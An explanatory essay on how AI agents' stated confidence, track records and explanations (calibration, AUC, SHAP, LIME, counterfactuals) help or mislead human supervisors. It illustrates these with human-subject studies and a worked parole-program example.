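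Without a check for unfamiliar inputs, a program's confidence can rise when it should fall. Suppose a logistic regression computes the score for reoffending as 3 minus 0.1 for each year of age. For a 35-year-old man, the predicted chance of reoffending is 38%, so the program is 62% confident that he will not reoffend. For an 85-year-old, the predicted chance is 0.4%, and the confidence rises to 99.6%. But the data included nobody that old, so the formula is extrapolating from other ages. Cancro and colleagues advise treating high confidence as useless when the agent also reports that the input is probably out of distribution. The prediction may still be right, but past cases no longer show how reliable the confidence figure is.

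### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the frequency of success, so that claims made at 80% are right 80% of the time. To measure how far an agent falls short, researchers usually sort its claims into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of claims:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

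Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b and N is the total. An agent that states 95% confidence every time and is right in 80 of 100 cases has a calibration error of 15 percentage points.

Perfectly calibrated confidence may still not help a supervisor choose which recommendations to accept. Suppose two agents are each right in 80 of the same 100 cases. The *uniform* agent reports 80% confidence every time. The *discriminating* agent reports 95% on 60 cases and gets 57 of them right, and reports 57.5% on the other 40 and gets 23 right. Both are perfectly calibrated. But a supervisor who has time to check 40 cases will find about 8 of the uniform agent's 20 errors by picking cases at random, and 17 of the discriminating agent's 20 by picking the 40 it reported at 57.5%.

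The usual measure of this second quality is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. *Beyond Accuracy* calls the quality "metacognitive sensitivity", and forecasters call it discrimination or resolution. Confusingly, some researchers also call it calibration. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), which evaluates 20 language models on six benchmarks, uses "calibration" in this sense throughout.

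An agent can also distinguish strong cases from doubtful ones without being well calibrated. An *inflated* agent, for example, has the same 60 strong cases and 40 doubtful ones as the discriminating agent but reports 99% confidence in the strong cases and 90% in the doubtful ones.

| Agent | Confidence reported | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score | Errors found in 40 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
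| Uniform | 80% on all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 | 8 |
| Discriminating | 95% on 60, 57.5% on 40 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.126 | 17 |
| Inflated | 99% on 60, 90% on 40 | 15.4 points | 0.78 | 0.169 | 17 |

The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. The score penalises both faults in a single number. The inflated agent scores worse than the uniform one, although it is far more useful to someone deciding which files to open.

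Calibration matters again when the supervisor weighs how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is twice as bad as rejecting a right one, which puts the threshold for accepting at 67%, and the supervisor has no opinion of their own. With the uniform agent, the supervisor accepts everything and makes 20 errors that count 2 each, for a loss of 40. With the discriminating agent, the supervisor rejects the 40 doubtful recommendations, for a loss of 29. The inflated agent's 90% is well above the threshold, so a supervisor who takes the figures literally accepts everything, and the loss is 40 again.

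Inflated confidence is the easier fault to repair. Developers can use cases with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. *Temperature scaling*, for example, divides all of a model's scores by one fixed number. In a yes-or-no task, dividing by about 2.1 turns 95% confidence into 80%. The cases stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, raising the AUC typically requires changing the model's design or training.

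Even calibrated confidence needs adjusting when the supervisor disagrees, as the headline 80% did in the earlier example, where it fell to 57%. If the supervisor is right 75% of the time, is equally good at all kinds of case, and makes errors independently of the agent's, a disagreement lowers the discriminating agent's 95% to 86% and its 57.5% to 31%. The supervisor should therefore keep their own answer in the 40 doubtful cases, where they will be right in 30 and the agent in 23. The pair will then get 87 right altogether instead of 80.

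### What happens when people see the agent's confidence

The classic evidence that showing a system's confidence helps comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, put 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely.

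These pilots were experts, could tell from the aircraft's behaviour whether a response was working, and had time to try the opposite one. A doubtful reading could therefore lead to a better action.

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether a target was present. An automated aid then gave its confidence that a target was present as 25%, 50% or 75%. These figures were accurate, since targets appeared in the matching share of trials at each confidence level. As the aid's confidence rose, the students reported more targets, including more that were not there. When the images were poor, they reported targets in 41% of the target-free trials at the lowest confidence and 81% at the highest.

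Spain and Bliss's averages suggest that students shown poor images should have relied more on the displayed confidence figure. At 75% confidence, they were right about 64% of the time, but answering "target" every time would have made them right in 75% of trials. At 25% confidence, they were right about 53% of the time, and always answering "no target" would again have given 75%. They could hardly see the targets in these images, so their own judgement mostly added noise. Spain and Bliss describe the extra false alarms as a cost of showing confidence and compare them to automation bias, but they came from students adjusting their answers in the right direction, though not far enough.

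Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, wanted to compare people and a model more fairly. They recruited 72 people online, who used eight census attributes, such as occupation and marital status, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants practised on 20 cases with feedback, then did 40 more, earning 5 cents for each right answer and losing 2 for each wrong one. On each case they made their own prediction, then chose between it and the model's. Some saw a message that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar individuals.

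The experimenters drew equal numbers of cases from each band of model confidence between 50% and 100%, so a calibrated model should be right about 75% of the time. The model they tested was right about that often, and people working alone were right 65% of the time.

Participants who did not see the model's confidence switched to its answer at about the same rate whether that confidence was high or low. Those who saw it switched much more often when it was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less when it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared when participants had to decide whether to hand the decision to the model without seeing its prediction. The display therefore helped participants adjust their trust case by case, as its designers had hoped, but it did not significantly change the accuracy of the final answers.

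This seems to be because the people and the model found the same cases hard. On average, the participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, including the lowest, so when they were warned that the model was unsure and relied on their own judgement instead, that judgement was no better. The same thing happens in the worked example if the supervisor is still right in 75 cases overall, but in 85% of those where the discriminating agent is confident and only 60% of those where it is doubtful. If the supervisor keeps their own answer in the 40 doubtful cases, they now get 24 right, against the agent's 23. The gain from perfectly calibrated, discriminating confidence therefore shrinks from seven right answers to one.

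Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second model without marital status, the most important attribute, and telling them the model lacked it. This model was almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84% on ordinary cases), and people relied on it just as much. In a follow-up, nine people saw a chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction. They switched no more selectively than people who saw only the prediction, though a group that small could have revealed only a large effect.

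*Beyond Accuracy* reports an experiment that varied how well an AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones (AUC), which neither of the other two studies did. In it, 110 people watched three-second animations of falling dots in four colours and named the most common colour. They then saw an AI's answer, with a confidence from 0 to 100, and could change their own. The experimenters invented the AIs, so they could set accuracy and AUC independently. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time.

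| AI accuracy | AUC of AI confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People ended up about as accurate as the AI when its confidence was uninformative, and beat it by 12 points when its confidence almost perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. That last AI was no better at the task than the people it advised, but they still reached 78% accuracy because they could tell from its confidence when to use it.

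This experiment is the cleanest evidence that people decide better when an agent's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, but its conditions favoured that result. Participants saw the right answer after each of their 100 trials, so they could learn how far to trust the AI's confidence, whereas an examiner may wait years to find out whether a released inmate reoffends. People's mistakes about dots also had no reason to coincide with the errors of a simulated AI, which removed the obstacle that Zhang and colleagues had run into.

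### When combining by confidence can help at all

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, express that obstacle as a mathematical limit. (They are not the Guo and Wu of the house-price experiment.) They consider any rule that produces a joint answer from a person's answer, an AI's answer and the confidence of each. They claim that the joint answer can be more accurate than the better party's only if the correlation between the two parties' errors is below a threshold. This correlation is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if both always err on the same cases. For two equally accurate parties who do little better than chance, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy.

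Their example is a pair of radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. The claim is that no use of confidence will help if the two trained at the same institution and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, but that it can help if the correlation is 0.4. Correlation matters so much because it affects how often the radiologists disagree. At 0.8, they disagree on only 7.5 cases in 100, so even a perfect method of picking the right one would raise their accuracy to just under 79%. At 0.4, they disagree on 22.5 cases in 100, and the same method would raise it to about 86%.

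The existence of a sharp threshold is harder to accept. If two equally accurate people ever disagree, and their confidence gives any clue to who is right, then following the more confident one is more accurate than relying on either alone. An impossibility result must therefore depend on the paper's particular assumptions about how confidence arises. Some of the paper's statements also conflict. According to the text, nearly perfect agents need almost uncorrelated errors, but the approximate formula would put their threshold close to 1. One of the bounds guarantees a gain that can exceed the better party's error rate.

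Guo, Wu and Yiu's data are more persuasive than their formulas. They formed 4,000 pairs of a person and an AI model to sort images into 16 categories. Pairs below the predicted threshold gained 4.2% on average from combining their answers by confidence, while those above it gained 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. Gains were also larger when one party's confidence was much better than the other's at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. These results concern formulas that combine finished answers, so a person and an AI who arrive at a new answer through conversation could do better.

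### Confidence that language models put into words

Most people who use a language model see its confidence as a phrase such as "I'm fairly certain" or a percentage it writes on request, not as its internal probabilities. That percentage is generated text, like the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, which differs from how often they are right when they express it.

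*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-following models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The probabilities that the same models assign to their words separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better, so much of the information inside the model about correctness is missing from the confidence statement the user reads. The paper cites work by Miao and Ungar in which the internal signal that tracks correctness and the one that drives stated confidence appear to point in unrelated directions, which may help explain the gap.

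Larger models do better, but unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) computed Brier scores for 15 leading models from the confidence they stated in words. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline, which is apparently, judging by its name, a guesser that reports its odds honestly. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence has a Brier score of 0.188, while an agent that is right 80% of the time but always claims certainty has a worse score of 0.2.

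People appear to benefit when models' explanations convey their confidence well. *Beyond Accuracy* cites a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in which such explanations helped people identify more accurately which answers were likely to be right.

Supervisors often want to know an agent's chance of success before it begins a long task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate this chance before, during and after a task. The agents were overconfident in every comparison. Some predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. An engineer who takes the 77% literally, and thinks accepting bad work is as harmful as rejecting good work, will accept everything such an agent produces and be wrong nearly four times in five.

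Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work, though the differences were not always significant. This is surprising because the agent has more information after the task, but whatever misunderstanding caused a mistake may well shape the review too. Asking the agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work succeeded gave the best calibration, so a supervisor who can choose the question has an easy way to improve calibration.

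### Confident errors, and what confidence can still tell a supervisor

A flaw in an agent's inputs or training data can distort both its answer and its confidence, as the mistyped age did. Comparing several models does not guard against this if they were all trained on the same flawed records, because they will give the same wrong answer and the calculated epistemic uncertainty will be very low.

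Calibration tests can miss such faults because they compare confidence with whatever outcome the developers recorded. Suppose the police arrest people from one district more readily than people from other districts for the same behaviour. A program trained on arrests may predict future arrests with perfectly calibrated confidence and still overstate the chance that somebody from that district will commit a crime. Calibration can also fail to carry over to new conditions. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites evidence that models' self-assessments become less reliable when the questions differ from those they trained on.

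High confidence is thus weak evidence when nobody has tested the agent on similar cases. A drop in its confidence is more informative. If an agent gives 99% to most requests and 90% to a few, the few may be the ones that most need a second look, even if 90% is far too high, as was the case with the inflated agent. If an agent reports near-certainty on everything, the supervisor can disregard its confidence.

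An agent's stated probabilities can help a supervisor judge which problems it is more likely to solve, even near the limit of its ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its stated probabilities had an AUC of 0.714, which means that when a conjecture it settled was compared with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher probability about 71% of the time. That makes the probabilities useful for ranking the conjectures, especially since the model had already left out those it rated below 50%, which tends to make the rest harder to tell apart.

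A mathematician with limited time could reasonably start with the conjectures at the top of that list. But a high figure isn't enough reason to believe the resulting proof, since with an AUC of 0.714 many failures also have high figures. To turn the figures into chances of success, the mathematician would also need to know how often claims at each level had turned out right.

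## Track record

The mathematician lacked the agent's track record, which is its successes divided by its attempts over some set of past cases. Cancro and colleagues call this "historic performance". An agent can report it for all its test cases or only for those similar to the present one, and a supervisor can keep their own tally while watching the agent work.

Cancro and colleagues also include under this heading some figures that don't measure the agent's success. One is that 58% of people aged 18 to 29 reoffended. This describes the people, and a program could be right about nearly all of them or very few. Another is that one in three colleagues sold at the price the agent recommended, which shows how often they followed the advice but not whether it was good.

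### Which past cases to count

Suppose the parole program recommends releasing a 56-year-old man serving his first sentence, for burglary. The program's record on cases with known outcomes depends on which earlier inmates the examiner compares him with.

| Past cases counted | Program right | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inmates | 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |
| Property offences | 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
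| Property offences, over 50 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Property offences, over 50, first sentence | 3 of 4 | 75% | 30% to 95% |

Each row describes people more like this man than the row above, but rests on fewer of them. The intervals come from Wilson's formula, where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

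For 18 successes in 20, this gives 0.836 ± 0.137, or about 70% to 97%. Roughly speaking, a count of 18 would be unsurprising if the true success rate were anywhere in this range. The 80% success rate for property offenders in general is well inside it, so the program may be no better with those over 50 than with the rest.

If the examiner needs to be 80% sure before following a recommendation to release, a record of 18 out of 20 leaves some doubt. At the same success rate, it would take about 70 cases to bring the lower end of the interval above 80%.

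One way to use both rows is to let the broader class stand in for some missing cases:

estimate = (n₀ × b + k) / (n₀ + n)

b is the success rate in the broader class, k is the number of successes among the n narrower cases, and n₀ is how many cases the broader rate counts for. If the broader rate is 80% and counts for 20 cases, 18 successes out of 20 give an estimate of 85%. In the next row down, 85% becomes the broader rate, and 3 successes out of 4 give an estimate of 83%. The right n₀ depends on how much success rates vary between classes like these. If they hardly vary, n₀ should be large, so that the estimate stays close to the broader rate.

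An examiner can quote 90% or 75% depending on whether they already want to release the man, so the class should be chosen before anyone looks at the rates.

The examiner's own disagreements with the program are also a very relevant comparison class. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the agent was right in 20 of 35 disagreements. That is the rate the supervisor needs, but with so few cases its interval runs from 41% to 72%. Like overall accuracy, it can't show which individual recommendations are wrong.

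A percentage alone also doesn't show how few cases it may be based on. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) told some participants that the AI had been right on one set of transcripts out of five, "equal to a 20% accuracy rate". That figure is exact for those five sets, but as a forecast for further sets it has an interval from 4% to 62%.

### Stated and observed accuracy

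A supervisor usually sees the developers' record of an agent first, then forms another from experience. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how people combine the two. In the experiment, 1,994 online workers predicted whether each of 40 speed daters wanted to see their date again. Workers answered, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. The researchers told some workers that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and told others nothing about it. All workers saw the same predictions. Halfway through, a screen showed each worker their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

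Before that screen, workers told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than those told 60%, 70% or nothing. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4% afterwards, which was still a detectable effect. Paying a bonus for right answers made no detectable difference.

Another 757 workers read that a model's accuracy was 60% or 90%, then observed an accuracy of 55% or 100%. The stated figure still had a detectable effect after an observed 100%, but not after 55%. This is odd, because 20 right answers out of 20 are about as unlikely at a true rate of 60% as 11 out of 20 are at 90%, with both probabilities below one in 10,000. Workers who had read 60% apparently still trusted the model less because of it, even though the model had just made no mistakes. In a third experiment, with 1,042 workers and a wider gap between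 the stated figures (50% and 90%), the stated figure had an effect even after an observed 55%.

The milder result, 16 right out of 20, should have influenced people less. Its interval runs from 58% to 92%, while the stated figures came from 500 test cases. A worker had little reason to abandon a stated 90% unless they suspected that the new daters differed from the old ones, which is often a sensible suspicion outside a laboratory.

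Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model, so their results can't show whether anyone became better at spotting its errors. Other evidence suggests that people do much worse than they could with a model's help, even when they know its record. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people were given a model that was right 90% of the time and were told its accuracy, but they were right only 65% of the time. Even when the researchers falsely described this model as 60% accurate, people agreed with it more than with a model that really was 60% accurate, so something in its answers influenced them.

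### Early errors and slow learning

An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 41% chance of making at least one error in its first five cases. A supervisor who stops using it after an early error will never see the successes that would correct the impression that it is unreliable, whereas one who starts out too trusting will keep using it and see errors that can correct that trust.

The formula for combining records also shows how far one error should move a belief. Suppose a supervisor thinks an agent is right 70% of the time and gives that belief the weight of nine cases. One more success should raise it to 73%, and one failure should lower it to 63%. Yin and colleagues cite work by Yu and others in which failures affected trust more than successes did. Some of that asymmetry is justified, because a failure is more surprising than a success when an agent is usually right.

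In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared people with this kind of calculation. In their study, 240 people worked through ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures, in varying order. For each one, they either answered themselves or let a simulated AI answer, then saw the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel problems and 90% of the picture questions.

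People moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, given how firmly they held their starting beliefs. The failure that should lower a supervisor's estimate from 70% to 63% would lower a typical participant's to only about 66%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single error generally destroys trust. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people who learned the outcomes tended to rely on an AI more over time, but less right after a bad experience.

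People also carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. Someone who has never seen an AI plan a trip needs some basis for a first estimate, and a system that does one thing badly may well do others badly. But carry-over does harm when the AI's abilities vary as sharply across tasks as they did here. A person who came from the picture questions would begin the grammar task expecting far too much.

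### When nobody reports the outcome

Biswas and colleagues' participants learned the right answer every time. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) withheld the right answers from some participants. Their third experiment involved 420 students, some of whom discussed five two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of.

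When students learned the right answer after each conversation, the model talked 67% of them out of their last answer if the model had been right in earlier conversations, and 21% if it had been wrong. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Four conversations with a model that was wrong every time did not make these students detectably harder to persuade, although students in a similar earlier experiment did rate such a model as somewhat more error-prone.

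The 67% matters as much as the failure to learn. Those students had learned the record correctly, and it led them to drop a right answer. They had reason to do so, because the questions were chosen so that two of their first four confident answers were wrong, and the model had been right all four times. A good record makes people more likely to accept the next recommendation, whether it is right or wrong.

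A model could still persuade people after feedback showed them its bad record. In the first experiment, a model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of students on the last question, which they felt unsure about. Trust in the model tended to start high and fall with evidence of error, so a supervisor who never receives such evidence may keep trusting it as much as at the start.

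*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people without feedback on a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with answers they feel confident about. In the first phase of a speed-dating task, 301 people each worked with one of three models, all 70% accurate. The models matched most people's confident answers on 40%, 70% or 100% of the 20 questions. In the second phase, people relied most on the model that had agreed with them most, whether it was right or wrong.

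This heuristic works if people's confident answers are right, but the majority's confident answers were wrong on six of those 20 questions. The model with 100% agreement repeated all six mistakes. The model with 40% agreement was right on all six, yet people relied on it least. When Lu and Yin told another group how accurate the model had been in the first phase, people based their reliance on that figure, and agreement no longer affected it. An overall success rate can therefore help by replacing agreement, which is a worse guide.

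The examiner's private tally is also skewed because it includes outcomes only for inmates the examiner released. Suppose the program recommends refusing parole to 100 inmates, 60 of whom would reoffend if released. The examiner overrules it for ten inmates with unusually good prospects, and two reoffend. In the tally, the program's recommendations to refuse parole were right in two cases out of ten. The other 90 inmates are missing from the tally because they stayed in prison.

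### When a record stops applying

A track record describes one version of an agent doing one kind of work. Jones and colleagues ran their first experiment with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, so anything users had learned about its strengths applies to a model they can no longer use.

An update can lead a supervisor to accept new errors even when it makes the agent more accurate overall. Suppose the old version was right in 90 of 100 cases and the new one is right in 93. The new version might fix eight of the ten old errors and introduce five new ones. A supervisor who had stopped checking the kinds of cases that the old version always got right would miss those five, and could not detect them from the higher accuracy figure.

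If an updated agent is similar to the previous version, the supervisor can keep the old record as evidence but give it less weight. Suppose the old version succeeded in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the supervisor counts that as only nine successes in ten. If the new version then gets three of its first five cases right, the estimated success rate falls to 80%. With the old record at full weight, the estimate would stay at about 90%, and a real decline would take hundreds of new cases to become obvious.

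An agent's track record can become misleading when its work changes, even if the agent stays the same. An engineer who sees a language model handle small repairs well will probably give it larger ones, and its record on small repairs then overstates its chances of success. A benchmark score has this weakness from the start because it counts successes on a fixed set of test problems rather than on the engineer's own work.

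### Task-specific records for language models

A general-purpose language model needs a separate track record for each kind of request, and few users could compile these records themselves. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes building them from Chatbot Arena, a dataset of votes by people who compared two models' answers to the same prompt and picked one or declared a tie.

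Gu's method first turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorts the prompts into 30 clusters of similar requests. A model's "capability profile" is its win rate in each cluster, meaning the share of its comparisons that it won. The share of ties in a cluster is the "coordination-risk cue". When a request arrives, the system would show the user what type of task it appears to be and let the user correct this. It would then pick the model with the highest win rate for that type and display the reasons. If the tie rate exceeded a set threshold, the system would add safeguards, such as a clarifying question or a second model to check the first.

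Gu tested whether the clusters help a statistical model predict which answer voters preferred and how difficult a prompt was. Predictions got worse without the clusters. But predicting the preferred answer also required the content of both answers, which nobody has when deciding where to send a request. Gu did not test the cues on people, so it is unknown whether they would improve anyone's decisions.

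A win rate may be a poor guide to accuracy, because voters can prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. It also depends on the opponents. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons could be right 95% of the time or 30%. The tie rate is even harder to interpret, because voters may declare a tie when both answers are bad or when both are fine. The system might therefore call for extra checks on the easiest requests. Small samples are again a problem, since 20 models and 30 clusters make 600 separate win rates to estimate. The dataset also consists of single prompts and answers, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps using other software before it finishes.

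### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some developers to supply a track record. Article 13 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) covers high-risk systems, which include certain tools for assessing whether someone will reoffend. Providers must give the organisations that use such a system instructions stating its intended purpose, the accuracy they have tested and users can expect, and how they measured it. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, the system's performance for the specific people or groups it is meant for. They must cover any changes to the system and its performance that the provider had already planned when the system was first formally assessed.

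These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as those in law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Article 13 sets no minimum number of cases behind an accuracy figure and does not require providers to report how often the system is right when its supervisor disagrees. It also largely lets the provider choose the comparison class. The instructions for the parole program might give 90% for all inmates and 80% for property offenders, and the examiner would still have to decide how well either figure applies to a 56-year-old burglar on his first sentence.

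## Influential inputs, changed inputs and similar cases

A success rate for property offenders does not show why the program recommended releasing this burglar. Developers can use a predictive model to compute three kinds of explanation for a single case: how much each input contributed to the output, what change to the inputs would reverse the output, and which past cases resemble this one. Cancro and colleagues call these influence, sensitivity and case-based content.

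A very small parole program is enough to work through all three:

score = 0.4 × prior offences − 0.05 × (age − 25)

The program recommends refusing parole when the score is above 1. A man of 30 with four prior offences scores 1.6 − 0.25 = 1.35, so it recommends refusal.

### Which inputs drove the score

An examiner can read each input's contribution from a formula this simple. The man's prior offences add 1.6 and his age subtracts 0.25, so his record led to the refusal, while his age counted slightly in his favour.

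That is true when he is compared with a 25-year-old who has no prior offences and scores zero. Suppose the developers instead compare him with the average inmate, who is 35, has two prior offences and scores 0.3. His two extra offences now add 0.8, and being five years younger adds 0.25. His age now counts against him, although neither he nor the formula has changed. Both accounts are correct, but a bar chart of either could mislead the examiner if it doesn't show the baseline.

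When inputs interact, their contributions also depend on the order in which they are changed. Suppose the program adds another 0.3 for anyone under 35 with at least four prior offences, which raises this man's score to 1.65. Starting from the average inmate, changing the offences first adds 0.8, and changing the age then adds 0.55. In the opposite order, age adds 0.25 and the offences add 1.1. SHAP, a widely used method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, averages over all possible orders. Here it gives 0.95 to the offences and 0.40 to age, which together make up the difference from the average inmate's score.

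LIME, a method from 2016, needs no access to the model's formula. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The copies most like the original count most in the fit. If the input is text, LIME makes the copies by removing words, and the screen can highlight the words whose removal changed the output most.

The examiner can use a list of contributions to spot an irrelevant input. If the man's prison wing had added 0.5 to the score, for example, the examiner would have a good reason to doubt the refusal. The examiner can also spot a missing fact, since the job waiting for the man is not on the list.

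But the list does not show whether 0.4 is the right weight for an offence. Every 30-year-old with four prior offences gets the same score and the same contributions, including those who would never offend again. The examiner can therefore tell right refusals from wrong ones among these men only by combining the explanation with information the program doesn't have, such as the job.

### What would reverse the recommendation

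A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would produce a different output. If the man had three prior offences instead of four, he would score 0.95 and the program would recommend release. It would also recommend release if he were 37, because his score would then be exactly 1. Cancro and colleagues quote an example from Wang and Yin in which a program would have predicted that a defendant was unlikely to reoffend if she had been 29 instead of 26.

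Any of several changes to the inputs can usually reverse an output, so developers have to choose which to display. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw three such changes for each loan application. Developers often choose the smallest change, but comparing changes in different inputs, such as offences and age, requires a common scale. If the standard deviation is two offences for criminal records and ten years for age, removing one offence is a change of 0.5 standard deviations, which is smaller than the 0.7 for adding seven years.

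Counterfactuals help a supervisor decide what to check. If one of the man's four offences is a duplicate entry, or a court has since overturned the conviction, the agent would no longer recommend refusal, so a call to the records office is well worth making. A man of 30 with seven prior offences would score 2.55, and his recommendation would change only if four of those entries were false. In the cost-benefit account of checking, a counterfactual reduces the effort of a check by narrowing it to one fact.

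The counterfactual does not show what would change the man's behaviour. For example, entering 37 as his age does not show how keeping him in prison for seven years would affect him. A score far from the threshold is also no more likely to be right, since a badly chosen weight can produce extreme scores. No counterfactual will mention his job, because it is not an input.

### Which past cases look alike

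The developers could also show the examiner the most similar past inmate who reoffended after release and the most similar one who did not.

| | Prior offences | Age | Score | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man at the hearing | 4 | 30 | 1.35 | Unknown |
| Nearest case who reoffended | 4 | 32 | 1.25 | Reoffended |
| Nearest case who did not | 3 | 31 | 0.90 | Did not reoffend |

With the same standard deviations as before, the man who reoffended is 0.2 units away and the man who did not is 0.51 units away. If the developers forget to put the inputs on a common scale, the distances become 2 and 1.4, and the man who did not reoffend becomes the closer match.

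The examiner can read both files to check whether the cases are really alike. The program might record "4" for both men's convictions when the man who reoffended had four for assault and the man at the hearing has four for fare-dodging, all from the same winter.

Two cases can't show how often similar men reoffend. If 90% of them didn't reoffend, the developers could still find one who did, and the examiner might remember his story longer than a percentage. The cases also don't show how the program reached this score, because its formula doesn't look up past inmates. A program that predicted by taking a vote among the most similar past cases would look them up.

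### When the explanation misreports the model

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what produced the output. Methods such as LIME describe a simplified copy of the model, and the copy can be wrong.

Suppose the parole program stops counting at four prior offences, so that five or six add 1.6, just as four do. A method that fits a straight line to the results for two to six offences, weighting each equally, will estimate that each offence adds 0.2. But going from three offences to four adds 0.4, and going from four to five adds nothing. An examiner who suspects a duplicate entry might subtract 0.2 from 1.35, get 1.15, and conclude that the error makes no difference. With one fewer offence, the program would actually give 0.95 and recommend release.

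*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research in which different explanation methods often gave conflicting accounts of the same model and case. A conflict doesn't always mean that one of the accounts is unfaithful, since the methods may have used different baselines. But an examiner who sees only one explanation won't know about the conflict. An advantage of counterfactuals is that the examiner can test one by entering three offences and running the program again.

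### Highlighted words and similar reviews

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) describes an early experiment with influential inputs and similar cases. It used 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by paid online workers. Lai and Tan trained a program that gives each word a weight, and it correctly classified 87% of the 320 reviews held out from training. Other online workers then each judged whether 20 of these reviews were genuine, with 80 workers for each version of the display.

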